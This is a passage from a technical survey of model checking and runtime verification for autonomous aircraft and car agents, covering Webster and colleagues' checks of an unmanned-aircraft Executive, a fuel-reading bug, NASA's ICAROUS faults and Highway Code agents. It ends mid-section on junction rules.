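Before 2011, researchers had used model checkers on unmanned aircraft, for example to check that a group of aircraft searching an area together kept certain safety properties. Webster and colleagues instead wanted to show that a program is equivalent to a human pilot, even if only in a few respects. They checked a small agent in 2011 and a much larger one in a study published in 2014, but neither agent flew a real aircraft.

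### Three rules, checked twice

The 2011 study covered the rules on head-on approaches, left turns near an aerodrome and clearance to taxi. Researchers at BAE Systems, a British aerospace company, advised on what the decision layer of an unmanned aircraft would typically contain.

The first version was a reactive agent, which followed if-then rules such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right" and had no goals or plans. Webster and colleagues modelled it in Promela as four processes that exchange messages: the decision layer, a collision sensor, a navigation manager that reports when the aircraft is off course, and air traffic control. The sensor and navigation manager could raise alerts at any time, and the controller could grant or refuse clearance. The model left out positions and speeds because its purpose was to check how the decision layer responds to each possible sequence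 of messages. SPIN verified that the agent obeyed all three rules, and each check took milliseconds.

The researchers then wrote a more capable version in Gwendolen, with 44 plans. It taxis, holds, lines up, takes off, navigates, avoids traffic and lands. They implemented the sensor, navigation manager and controller as Java code in the agent's environment. AJPF confirmed that the agent followed the same three rules, but each check took minutes or hours.

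For those three rules, AJPF took longer but gave the same verdicts that SPIN had already given on the simpler model. The slower method has other advantages. The Gwendolen program that AJPF checks can also be run, so the researchers could later connect the agent to a flight simulator by replacing the Java stand-ins with simulated sensors. Gwendolen also distinguishes between an aircraft that is taxiing, one that believes it is taxiing, one that wants to taxi and one that intends to. In Promela, a programmer would have to build these distinctions out of ordinary variables. When a property fails, AJPF can show what the agent believed and intended at that moment, which makes the fault easier to trace. With only a few more plans, the agent could also take into account which way the other aircraft meant to turn.

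In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster tried to keep these advantages while reducing the delay. They extended AJPF to turn an agent program into a model for SPIN, or for PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. The conversion may save time, and it lets researchers check kinds of property that AJPF's own logic cannot express.

### A planted fault

To see whether the check would catch an ordinary programming mistake, Webster and colleagues planted one in the Gwendolen agent. The mistake affects what the agent does when two alerts arrive together, one about an approaching object and one about the need to change heading. In simplified notation, the correct plan and the faulty plan are:

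```
correct:  +!decide(object, heading) <- +!avoid_object
faulty:   +!decide(object, heading) <- +!avoid_object, +!change_heading
```

The correct plan puts avoiding a collision ahead of navigation. The faulty plan gives the agent both goals. The agent turns right to avoid the object, then turns left to correct its course because it is near an aerodrome, where the rules call for left turns. Each turn follows a rule, but together they could take the aircraft back into the object's path.

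AJPF caught the fault when it checked the head-on rule, because after the second turn the agent believed that an object was approaching but no longer believed that its own direction was to the right. Sending the alerts one at a time would not have revealed the fault. AJPF also tries them together, because the stand-ins for the sensor and the navigation manager can send any combination.

This is a fair demonstration that the set-up works, but it can't show how many unknown faults the method would find, because the researchers already knew about this fault and had a property that matched it.

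The study was also narrow. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes its rules as a very small subset of the Rules of the Air and calls formalising the whole rule book impractical. Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, formalised many more in 2012, writing sixty of the rules in linear temporal logic. But according to Webster and colleagues, Liu concentrated on the translation and did not set out to check an aircraft's software. For that, someone also has to build an agent that can do everything the rule mentions, and a stand-in for every part of the world that the agent has to respond to.

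### The Executive

The researchers built a bigger agent for the 2014 study, the Executive, to fly a simulated aircraft from one airport to another. Its flight has eleven phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, ready for take-off, take-off, cruise, emergency avoidance, approach, landing, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. The current phase is one of the agent's beliefs, and the guards of many plans refer to it.

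The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems:

- the air traffic control radio
- the detect-and-avoid sensor, which looks for other aircraft
- the environment service, which reports weather and closed airspace
- the fuel system
- the navigation system
- the route planner
- the vehicle system, which reports faults and keeps track of the flight phase

The Executive polls these subsystems, requesting new information from each in turn and waiting for the reply. At the start of a flight, it also makes a series of requests in a fixed order. It gets its flight phase, fuel level and position, then requests clearance to taxi from the tower, and finally requests a taxi route from the planner, sending its position and fuel level. While it waits for one of these answers, it keeps polling the other subsystems.

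The researchers chose polling so that a flood of messages could not overwhelm the agent. Polling also makes the agent easier to check, because messages can arrive in fewer orders and the program has fewer states. But a warning about another aircraft has to wait until the Executive next polls the sensor. The proofs set no limit on that wait, since the formulas specify only that the Executive will "eventually" respond.

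### The 23 properties

The study lists 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air. Most of the rest come from interviews with experts about airmanship.

| Group | Number | What the Executive has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | 7 | Avoid other aircraft (three rules); have clearance to taxi, line up and take off; react to alerts about the 500-foot and 1,000-foot limits; stay at the ramp in some bad weather |
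| Airmanship: attention | 7 | Keep polling each of the seven subsystems |
| Airmanship: mission | 2 | Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop |
| Airmanship: fuel | 3 | Know the fuel level before taxiing, cruising and starting the approach |
| Airmanship: closed airspace | 2 | Divert around it (a weaker and a stronger version) |
| Measured distance | 1 | Stay at least 500 feet from another aircraft, in a model with real positions |
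| Housekeeping | 1 | Eventually delete every fuel reading |

The coverage is narrower than the number 23 suggests. Six of the seven properties about attention differ only in the name of the subsystem. The seventh, for the detect-and-avoid sensor, applies only during cruise and emergency avoidance. Three of the rules share one formula, but the rule on clearance needs three, so there are still 23 formulas in all.

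Some of the requirements would sound absurd to a pilot. One is that the commander no longer has to try to complete the mission once it is complete. Webster and colleagues admit that this is almost too obvious to state for a person, but they couldn't assume a program would behave this way, so they had to write the requirement down and check it.

The matching requirement, to pursue the mission until it is complete, is stricter than a sensible pilot would be, because it doesn't let the Executive give up a mission it has found to be impossible. The researchers recognise this and accept it for their prototype. The bad-weather formula keeps the aircraft at the ramp for ever once the weather and radio conditions are met, so an Executive that satisfied both formulas would stay there while still having the goal of completing its flight. Each formula may look reasonable on its own, so reviewers also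 need to check what behaviour the whole set permits.

### The fuel bug

Most, but not all, of the properties held when the researchers first checked them. The one failure the researchers describe in detail is the study's best evidence of how the method can help a programmer.

The property was the housekeeping one, which requires that if the Executive believes it has a certain fuel level, it will eventually stop believing it. Fuel levels fall during a flight, so an old reading becomes wrong. If the agent keeps it when a new one arrives, it has two conflicting beliefs about its fuel. A plan that needs the fuel level has a guard that matches any belief of the form "fuel level F", so either one satisfies it. The Executive could therefore send the planner the old, higher figure and approve a route that the aircraft does not have enough fuel to fly.

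AJPF explored 28 states and reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. To find the cause, the researchers ran the check again in a slower mode that prints all the agent's beliefs and intentions at each step. The printout showed the aircraft at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination, with a reading of 200 litres still in its memory.

The researchers first suspected the plans for approach and landing, because the Executive makes its last fuel request just after landing, but those plans did delete the reading. They then went through the whole program and found that the Executive receives a fuel level when it plans the first taxi, the approach and the final taxi. Only two of these three points had a matching deletion. The one at the start of the flight was missing, and the researchers fixed this by adding a single deed to one plan.

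| | Faulty program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | Property proved |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states explored | 28 | 365 |
| Times the checker backed up | 0 | 625 |

The second run took about 21 times as long because a model checker can stop at the first violation but has to explore every branch to prove that there are none. According to the dates in the logs, the check that found the bug finished on the afternoon of 12 September 2012, and the proof of the repaired program finished the next afternoon.

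The researchers had already flown the Executive in a flight simulator without noticing the problem. The aircraft had plenty of fuel in every scenario they tried, so a wrong figure did not affect its decisions. They might have found the bug if they had simulated an aircraft minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to land.

Simulation could probably have exposed this error too. The log shows that the checker never backed up to try an alternative, so the violation was on the first path it explored, which was one complete flight. The old fuel reading was probably present in the simulated flights, and a tester who printed the agent's beliefs after landing would have seen it. The researchers found the bug because they had written down that fuel readings must not linger and had a tool that could check for this. The exhaustive search mattered after the repair, when it showed that no other path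 through the program left a reading behind.

The repair also shows why a changed program needs a full new check. The new deed deletes the fuel reading when the Executive asks for its main route. Another property requires the Executive to have a fuel reading when it orders the aircraft to fly that route. The reading has a different form in each formula, so the two may not conflict. However, Webster and colleagues report a new run only for the property that had failed. If every property took two hours, checking the other 22 again would take nearly two days of computer time. A manufacturer could easily do this for each release, though perhaps not for each small edit.

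### What the proofs assume

Webster and colleagues state their assumptions separately for each property. Together, these assumptions concern every part of the aircraft except the Executive.

For these checks, the researchers assume that the sensors are always accurate, as they are in the simulator, where they have direct access to the true state of the world. The fuel system never repeats an old reading, the environment service never reports a closure that does not exist, and the radio passes on new instructions as soon as the Executive polls it. The planner produces only taxi routes that the tower has cleared, always steers around other aircraft, and never returns an invalid diversion. The flight control system always carries out its orders correctly, so an order to taxi never ends in a take-off, and the aircraft doesn't leave the ramp until the Executive tells it to. The researchers also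 assume that a remote pilot can take over at any time.

These assumptions are all reasonable for a first study, but some of them take most of the difficult work for granted. Avoiding a collision is largely a matter of seeing the other aircraft and planning a path around it, so a manufacturer would need separate evidence that the sensor and the planner work.

Engineers can check some of the assumptions during flight. In a later keynote paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis suggests using runtime monitors, programs that watch the system as it operates, to confirm that the environment behaves as the proof assumed. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes similar monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without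 a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' C code was correct, and used randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. Monitors are still limited by what they can observe, and a wrong GPS signal is much harder to detect than a missing one.

### NASA's ICAROUS

The Liverpool researchers wrote their agents to suit the model checker, but a manufacturer is more likely to have existing software in an ordinary programming language. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) describes using SPIN on software of this kind, NASA's ICAROUS.

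ICAROUS is a prototype system for unmanned aircraft, written in C++ as a set of separate modules. Some modules keep the aircraft away from traffic and out of forbidden areas, and NASA had already formally verified the algorithms for both tasks. Researchers at Liverpool had done almost the reverse, proving properties of the decisions and assuming that the other parts worked. The decision layer in ICAROUS is a module called Cognition, which contains handlers, pieces of code for particular jobs such as taking off or landing. Each handler has a trigger, a condition that must be true before it can start. If several triggers are true at once, the handler with the highest priority runs.

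After take-off, a handler was supposed to start the aircraft on its flight plan, but the handler's trigger never became true. The NASA developers had worked around the problem by adding code that started the handler directly. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to find the cause.

The model covers Cognition, the guidance module and the simulator that drives them, but leaves out the modules for monitoring traffic and planning paths. It is a hand translation of the C++ and Python code into Promela, with names and structure kept close to the original so that people can compare the two. It doesn't represent positions. The flight plan has a fixed length of six, and the aircraft takes an arbitrary number of steps, from one to three, to reach each waypoint. The model has only three handlers, for taking off, starting the flight plan and landing.

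This small model was enough to show three faults, each of which came to light after the researchers had repaired the one before.

| Fault | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The flight plan never starts | Its trigger requires the mission state to be "flight", but no code sets that state | Set the state when the take-off handler finishes |
| The flight plan starts again and again | Every step of the handler reports success at once and the trigger stays true, so the handler keeps restarting | Send the plan in the first step, then keep the handler running |
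| The handler never runs its closing step | When the landing handler takes over, the program marks the earlier handler as done and skips that step | Run the closing step before marking the handler as done |

As with the fuel bug, the researchers first noticed the faults without an exhaustive search. SPIN can also run a model once at random and print what happens, and these printouts gave the first sign of each fault. The researchers then wrote a property for the behaviour they expected. SPIN produced a counterexample, and after the repair it proved the property. For the second fault, the property was that the program sets the flight plan exactly once. Humphrey and Muñoz conclude that simulation quickly finds the simpler errors, while model checking can find complex ones and show that a repair works.

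The study ended up with eight properties. All of them concern the internal order of events, such as reaching the last waypoint before registering a landing, and none is a rule of the air. The study is therefore evidence that model checking can help with real autonomy software, but it doesn't show that such software can pass the kind of check that the Executive passed.

The researchers then made the same repairs in an experimental version of the real code and removed the workaround. This version passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests, which check that the modules work together. The failed test involves the traffic monitor, which the model had left out, so the repaired model could satisfy every property while the repaired software still had a problem.

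The main drawback was the time it took people to build the model, but SPIN also had limits. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to check that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in the right order, but SPIN could not finish the check, even with much more memory, so they checked only the last two. The formula caused the problem because, in the worst case, checking time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators, and a list of waypoints in order needs many. Any rule that lists a long series of events could cause the same difficulty, even if the program is small.

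The simulator runs the modules one after another, which also made the model simpler. On board an aircraft, the modules run in parallel, and timing differences sometimes make the integration tests fail. SPIN was designed for such problems, but Humphrey and Muñoz left modeling the parallel version for later.

### Other checks, up to 2026

Some later projects reduce the gap between the model and the program by generating both from one description. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a tool for behaviour trees, a popular way of programming robots in which the program works through a tree of conditions and actions at every time step. From a single tree, the tool generates runnable Python code and a model for the model checker nuXmv. It also generates a Haskell version, which the developers use to test whether the Python code and the model behave alike.

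The tool's example is a drone on a grid that moves north, south, east or west at random. The property that the drone always eventually reaches its goal is false, and the counterexample is a drone that flies north and south for ever. However, the drone can always still reach its goal. Expressing that property requires a different logic, computation tree logic, which can describe what is possible as well as what happens on every run. This logic would suit the aircraft waiting for clearance to taxi, because the tower may refuse for ever but could grant clearance at any point.

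Abstract models can also restrict how an aircraft flies. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) presents a controller for a simulated drone in a neighbourhood with known obstacles, and proves that it navigates correctly on a grid if the drone never moves more than one square per step. To meet this condition, the drone had to fly slowly all the time. At higher speeds it broke the safety property and sometimes failed to make progress. Adding monitors to the behaviour tree let the drone fly faster, and the researchers used nuXmv to prove the new version safe.

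Other researchers check compiled-language code directly, which avoids having to write a separate model. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applied the tool ESBMC to collision-avoidance code for an unmanned aircraft. ESBMC does bounded model checking, which searches all behaviours up to a fixed number of steps, and here it tried arbitrary input values. The project also ran conventional tests, which initially exercised 62% of the statements and 39% of the branches in the file that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre. Part of the shortfall was in support functions that a code generator had added, but the low figures still show why it helps to have a method that doesn't depend on testers choosing the right inputs.

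Testing remains a strong alternative to model checking, and it works on large programs as they are. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports logic flaws that an automated testing system found in open-source drone autopilots, including PX4. Several resemble the fuel bug in that the software relies on outdated information. When an operator uploads a mission, PX4 checks it against the geofence, the boundary that the drone must not cross. If the operator then changes the geofence, PX4 does not reliably check the mission again. It can also accept a new home position inside a no-fly zone, and later guide the drone there when told to return home. In another case, PX4 acknowledged a command to pause, but the drone kept flying towards its next waypoint.

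Flaws can also come from how two programs interact. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested small drones by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs. On these drones, the application that runs the mission has its own states and depends on separate flight modes in PX4. Developers may, for example, set the application to react after 20 seconds without a signal and PX4 to react after 60, so the application has time to recover first. A proof about the application alone would have to assume that PX4 behaves as expected, just as the proofs about the Executive assume a faithful flight control system.

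Researchers also test BDI agents by simulation. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) ran 17 agents, one leader and 16 followers, each controlling a simulated aircraft, in a simulator that could handle thousands. Exhaustive checking at that scale would be far harder, since AJPF needed two hours to check one property of one agent. The agents' behaviour changed depending on how finely the simulator divided their reasoning into steps, so simulation results depend on modelling choices too.

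The flaws in PX4 suggest a practical way to use the Liverpool method without rewriting an autopilot in Gwendolen. The fuel property requires only that whenever the program holds a reading, it eventually discards it. An engineer could write a similar property for the geofence, requiring that after any change to the fence, the aircraft does not begin another leg of its mission until the software has rechecked the route. Testers could then look for violations in the existing code, and a model checker could try to prove the property for the small part of the program that handles missions.

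## Adding distances, sensor errors and flight simulation

The Executive's first formula for the 500-foot rule replaced the distance with a sensor alert. Whether the aircraft stays 500 feet away after an alert depends on how early the alert comes, how quickly the aircraft turns and how fast the other aircraft is approaching. The environment model contained only sensor messages, so the model checker had no distance to compare with 500 feet.

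Webster and colleagues call this an implicit environment model. To check the numerical distance, they built an explicit model that stores the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and calculates how far apart they are.

The 500-foot figure comes from a rule on low flying. The rule about other aircraft only forbids flying close enough to create a danger of collision, but the researchers assumed that a safe distance would be at least 500 feet and applied that figure throughout the flight.

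### One intruder and 1,001 sensor ranges

The researchers started from an encounter they had already flown in a simulator. The unmanned aircraft is cruising straight and level when another aircraft approaches head-on. At 20,000 feet the sensor alerts the Executive, which switches to emergency avoidance, and the aircraft turns right. The intruder does not react. Once it is out of range, the Executive returns to cruise and the aircraft turns left to rejoin its route. The researchers took the headings and timing of this manoeuvre from the simulator and wrote them into a small Java model of the airspace.

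They simplified a good deal. Both aircraft stay at a constant altitude. The Executive keeps only the plans it needs to avoid traffic. The sensor is a placeholder that reports any aircraft within range, whether or not it is on a collision course. The property is short:

```
□ ¬B separation_unsafe
```

The model adds this belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so here the agent's belief cannot differ from the modelled facts.

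With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one possible run. Webster and colleagues accept that checking a single run resembles an ordinary test, but argue that it offers more because the model checker examines every step and prints the states that led to any violation. They then varied the range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps. AJPF found that the property held for all 1,001 values.

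The 1,001 cases are less varied than they sound. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, reports that the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other at the longest sensor range and 944 feet at the shortest. Both distances are about 5.6% of the sensor range, as simple geometry predicts for two aircraft that fly in straight lines after an instant turn. In this model, an aircraft that passed at the shortest range would also pass in the other thousand cases. The intruder's speed and direction also affect the separation, but the researchers kept both fixed.

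### The missing 309 feet

The flight simulator models the aircraft's dynamics in much more detail than the checked model. At the longest sensor range, the smallest separation in the simulator was 820 feet, 309 feet less than in the checked model.

Webster and colleagues traced much of the difference to the turn. In their model, the aircraft's heading changed instantly from 0 to 10.6 degrees. The simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the turn took about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept approaching. When the researchers added the turn rate to their model, the separation fell to 929 feet. They ran the model checker again, and the 500-foot property still held at every range. One possible cause of the remaining 109-foot difference is the time the simulated aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still left out.

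This error could let an unsafe flight pass the check, because the model keeps the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. If the model's smallest separation were 550 feet, the checker would report a pass, but the simulated aircraft might come within about 440 feet of the intruder. At the longest range the error does no harm, since 820 feet leaves 320 to spare. But the researchers report comparing the model with the simulator only at that range, and the shortest range is the harder case.

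As a rough estimate, a slow turn should reduce the aircraft's separation by about the same amount at any sensor range, because the aircraft makes the same turn in each case.

| Source of the figure | Smallest separation, 20,000 ft range | Smallest separation, 16,700 ft range |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1,129 ft | 944 ft |
| Model with turn rate | 929 ft | about 744 ft (estimate) |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft | about 635 ft (estimate) |

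By this estimate, the simulated aircraft obeys the rule at every range checked, though its margin at the shortest range is only 135 feet. It would break the rule if the sensor range fell below about 14,300 feet. Under the first model, a sensor with a range of only 8,900 feet would have passed, so a manufacturer who relied on that model could have chosen a sensor that was far too weak.

A simple precaution is to prove a larger distance than the rule requires. If the formula required 650 feet instead of 500, a pass would allow for the known error of 109 feet, with 41 feet to spare. Engineers would first have to measure the error at several ranges and speeds. They would also need to test the simulator against a real aircraft, which Webster and colleagues could not do because theirs was only a virtual prototype.

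### What a detailed model can miss

Webster and colleagues explain why a more realistic model may not give a more reliable proof. Suppose the agent receives one sensor signal, which is on if an aircraft is approaching head-on and off if not. With an implicit model, the checker tries both values and so covers everything the agent might do in response. With an explicit model, the signal comes on only if a modelled aircraft actually flies into the right place. If none does, the checker never runs the avoidance plans, so it misses any fault in them.

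The fault planted in the 2011 agent, for example, appeared only when a traffic alert and a navigation alert arrived together. Checking the explicit model would probably not have revealed it, because the head-on encounter does not combine these alerts and the researchers had kept only the agent's avoidance plans.

They recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. An implicit model can show that the agent responds properly to every combination of messages, and an explicit one can then test the rules that contain numbers. They also suggest varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but this quickly multiplies the number of cases. Combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 100 headings would give about ten million.

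Other tools avoid stepping through values one at a time. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) mentions model checkers such as Kind 2 that handle real-valued variables directly. Platzer and Clarke used a proof assistant to show that a roundabout-style avoidance manoeuvre is free of collisions in all cases. This result is much more general than the head-on proof, but it requires both aircraft to perform the manoeuvre, whereas the intruder in the 2014 study took no action to avoid a collision.

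### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

The explicit model limited how far the sensor could see, but within that distance the sensor never failed. In their earlier technical report, Webster and colleagues had tried the reverse, a model with no distances and an unreliable sensor. They rebuilt their simple reactive agent for PRISM, which attaches probabilities to the branches of a model and calculates how likely a property is to hold. With a perfect sensor, the agent obeyed all three of the rules they had chosen with probability 1. They then gave the sensor an accuracy of 95%. In simplified form, the new instruction was:

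```
object approaching -> 0.95: emergency avoidance, turn right
                    + 0.05: continue normal flight
```

The researchers used PRISM to calculate the probability that, in every state of a run, the agent is in emergency avoidance if an object is approaching head-on. The probability was 0.867, so with a sensor that works 95% of the time, the agent complied fully on only about 87% of runs.

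Webster and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it probably occurs because the requirement must hold "in every state", so a run passes only if the agent responds to every approaching aircraft. If the misses are independent, the chance of a perfect run with n encounters is 0.95^n.

| Head-on encounters in the run | Chance of responding to all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90.25% |
| 3 | 85.7% |
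| 14 | 48.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

PRISM's result lies between the figures for two and three encounters. A mix of runs would produce it, for example if 21% had two encounters and 79% had three. The sensor is no worse than before, and the result would fall further if the modelled flight lasted longer. Anyone quoting a figure like 87% therefore has to say how much flying it covers.

Safety targets for aircraft limit the number of failures per flying hour. According to the technical report, a single failure that could be catastrophic must not occur more than once in a billion (10⁹) flying hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft meets another head-on once every 1,000 flying hours. A sensor that misses 5% of these encounters will miss one every 20,000 hours on average, which is 50,000 times the permitted rate if each miss is catastrophic.

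Most of the times the sensor misses an aircraft, there would be no collision, because the other pilot may turn or the two aircraft may pass at a safe distance anyway. But to meet the target in this example, those protections could fail in no more than one miss out of 50,000. Without them, the sensor could miss only one aircraft in a million.

The real figures could be better or worse. PRISM makes a new random draw for each alert, whereas a real sensor may miss several aircraft in a row for the same reason, such as fog. The model also leaves out false alarms, which the researchers considered less of a problem for the head-on rule. Near an aerodrome, though, a false alarm could make the aircraft turn right when another rule requires a left turn.

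The researchers chose the 95% as an input, and a manufacturer would have to measure it. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, by Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, proposes running small simulations of individual actions to obtain such numbers for a PRISM model of another unmanned aircraft.

### Using simulation to attack a proof

Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues compare the available methods by coverage and realism in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022). A proof covers every case in its model, but usually deals with one property at a time and depends on its assumptions. A physical test is realistic but covers few cases. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) notes that safety and ethics can rule out some physical experiments. Simulation comes between proofs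 and physical tests, and can check many rules at once in the same scene.

Schwammberger and colleagues want to simulate the situations where a proof is most likely to fail, including those at the limits of its assumptions and those where two separately proved rules require different actions. They use "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's strict sense, meaning that evidence is corroborated when someone has tried to refute it and failed. Their paper describes a plan and has no results yet.

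The 2014 comparison partly met that standard. It showed that the assumption of instant turns was wrong, and the researchers corrected their model. But they compared the two models at the longest sensor range, where the 500-foot property was least likely to fail. A simulation with a sensor range of 16,700 feet would have been a harder test.

### Noticing when an assumption fails

Simulation before delivery cannot establish how other people will behave afterwards. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can confirm assumptions about an environment until it is fixed. They propose proving the software correct under stated assumptions, then using a runtime monitor to check those assumptions in service.

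Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, tried this with a cruise-control agent for a car. The agent receives four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Dennis and colleagues had recommended checking an agent against every combination of its inputs. Ferrando and colleagues instead ruled out some combinations by assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated.

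The property was that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF needed 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds to prove this without the assumptions, and 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds with them.

The researchers then changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. When AJPF tried every combination, the new version did not satisfy the property, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger prevents the car from ever braking. It did satisfy the property when the researchers assumed that drivers never do this. In a simulator, they could crash the car verified under this assumption by accelerating when it was unsafe.

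Ferrando and colleagues had generated a monitor from the same description of the assumptions that AJPF had used, and it reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. It took about half a millisecond to process each event, which is fast enough for most purposes. But the monitor only detects that the proof no longer applies. It doesn't stop the car, so they suggest pairing it with a failsafe system, or using it during testing to find assumptions that developers need to correct. The assumption violated here was a poor one, since drivers do sometimes accelerate when they shouldn't.

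Some projects also make the system respond. The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) identifies which assumptions have failed so that the robot can try to recover. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a monitor helped keep a system safe in more situations than its original assumptions covered. The researchers left obstacles that cross the system's path to future work.

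These monitors, like those on NASA's drones, are limited by what they can observe. A monitor that watches messages cannot detect an aircraft that the 95% sensor misses, because no message arrives. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) criticise the usual assumption that a monitor has complete information, and extend runtime verification to cases where the monitor does not.

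Some cameras rely on a neural network that is too complex to prove correct. For these, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe. A monitor can check that condition in service, and engineers can use it when they train and test the network. For the head-on encounter, a comparable requirement might be that the sensor must report an approaching aircraft before it comes within 14,300 feet. Engineers could test a sensor against that figure, but not against a formula that contained only the word "alert".

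## Model checking car agents against the Highway Code

A car agent that works only with true-or-false beliefs can't calculate whether it is too close to the car in front, so Dennis and colleagues relied on another research group's proof about distance for their motorway agent. Their agent also follows two Highway Code rules by keeping to the left-hand lane and overtaking on the right. A later agent handles three of the rules on junctions. These rules are only a small part of the Code.

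### A motorway agent and a borrowed proof

Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars with adaptive cruise control never hit the car in front, provided they keep within certain limits. They used KeYmaera, a proof tool for systems that combine software with continuous movement. They started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars in any number of lanes. In the simplest case, the car behind can always brake. It can also stay still if it has already stopped, or choose any acceleration if it is a safe distance behind.

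"Safe" means that the car behind could still stop in time if everything went badly. In the worst case, it accelerates as hard as it can (A) for its whole reaction time (ε) and then brakes only at its guaranteed rate (b), while the car in front brakes as hard as any car can (B). Write x for position and v for speed, with f for the follower and l for the leader. The condition then works out as:

```
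x_f + v_f·ε + ½A·ε² + (v_f + A·ε)² / 2b  <  x_l + v_l² / 2B
```

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), and that A, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap then has to be more than 55 metres if the reaction time is half a second, and more than 77 metres if it is a full second.

Dennis and colleagues' agent does none of this arithmetic. It receives "safe" as a ready-made belief, one of the same four true-or-false inputs that Ferrando and colleagues' cruise-control agent has. AJPF tried every combination of the four, including a driver who presses both pedals at once, which a faulty sensor could report. It proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe:

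```
□( accelerate ⇒ B safe )
```

The researchers conclude that their agent keeps within the limits in Loos and colleagues' proof, but the printed property covers only part of those limits. Under those limits, a moving car that is too close to the car in front has to brake. An agent that held a steady speed a metre behind the car in front would still satisfy the property, because it would not be accelerating. The agent has a plan for braking when it no longer believes it is safe. To support their conclusion, the researchers would also need to prove that this plan always runs when it should.

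They would also need a time limit. The safe distance depends on ε, and the agent's reasoning takes up part of that time. AJPF has no clock, so someone has to measure how long the agent takes to respond and include it in ε. In the example, an extra half-second of reasoning would add 22 metres to the safe gap.

A second version of the agent can change lanes. Its standing goal is to be in the leftmost lane. When it detects a car ahead that it aims to pass, it switches to overtaking, waits until it believes a move to the right is safe, and moves out. Before moving back, it waits until there is no car in the left-hand lane that it would have to pass on the wrong side. AJPF proved that the agent changes lanes, in either direction, only if it believes the move is safe.

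The researchers wrote the two Highway Code rules into the agent's plans but did not check them. Their aim was to show that the extra rules and goals did not stop the agent from obeying the safety limits. They could have checked at least part of the overtaking rule with one more formula:

```
□( change_right ⇒ B car_ahead_in_lane )
```

The agent would probably pass, because the plan for moving right already has this belief in its guard.

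### Taxis on a grid

The taxi agent in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) has no road rules. It is written in Gwendolen and carries passengers around a grid of squares, some of which contain fixed obstacles. If the taxi cannot avoid a crash, it should hit the obstacle that would damage it least. AJPF proved that it does so after exploring 25,465 states, but only for one layout with one ride and three obstacles. The agent counts only damage to the vehicle, so its rule, taken literally, would make it hit a pedestrian instead of a wall.

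A follow-up paper, *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), drops this choice. If the taxi cannot avoid an obstacle, it hands control to the human driver if it believes the driver is ready, and otherwise sounds an alarm and brakes. On dangerous ground, such as ice, it follows the same rule but slows down instead of braking.

One of the four properties the researchers state is that the taxi slows down whenever it is on dangerous ground and the driver isn't ready. But if the taxi also faces an unavoidable obstacle, the braking plan comes first in the program, so the taxi never uses its separate "slow" action. A check that included this combination should report a violation even though braking is the more cautious response, so the formula needs an exception for emergencies.

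### Three junction rules, checked at two levels

Of these projects, the junction study by Alves and colleagues comes closest to checking a car against the Highway Code. It covers rules 170 to 172. The researchers chose junctions partly because American figures showed that 24% of vehicles in crashes had been turning or crossing at an intersection just beforehand.

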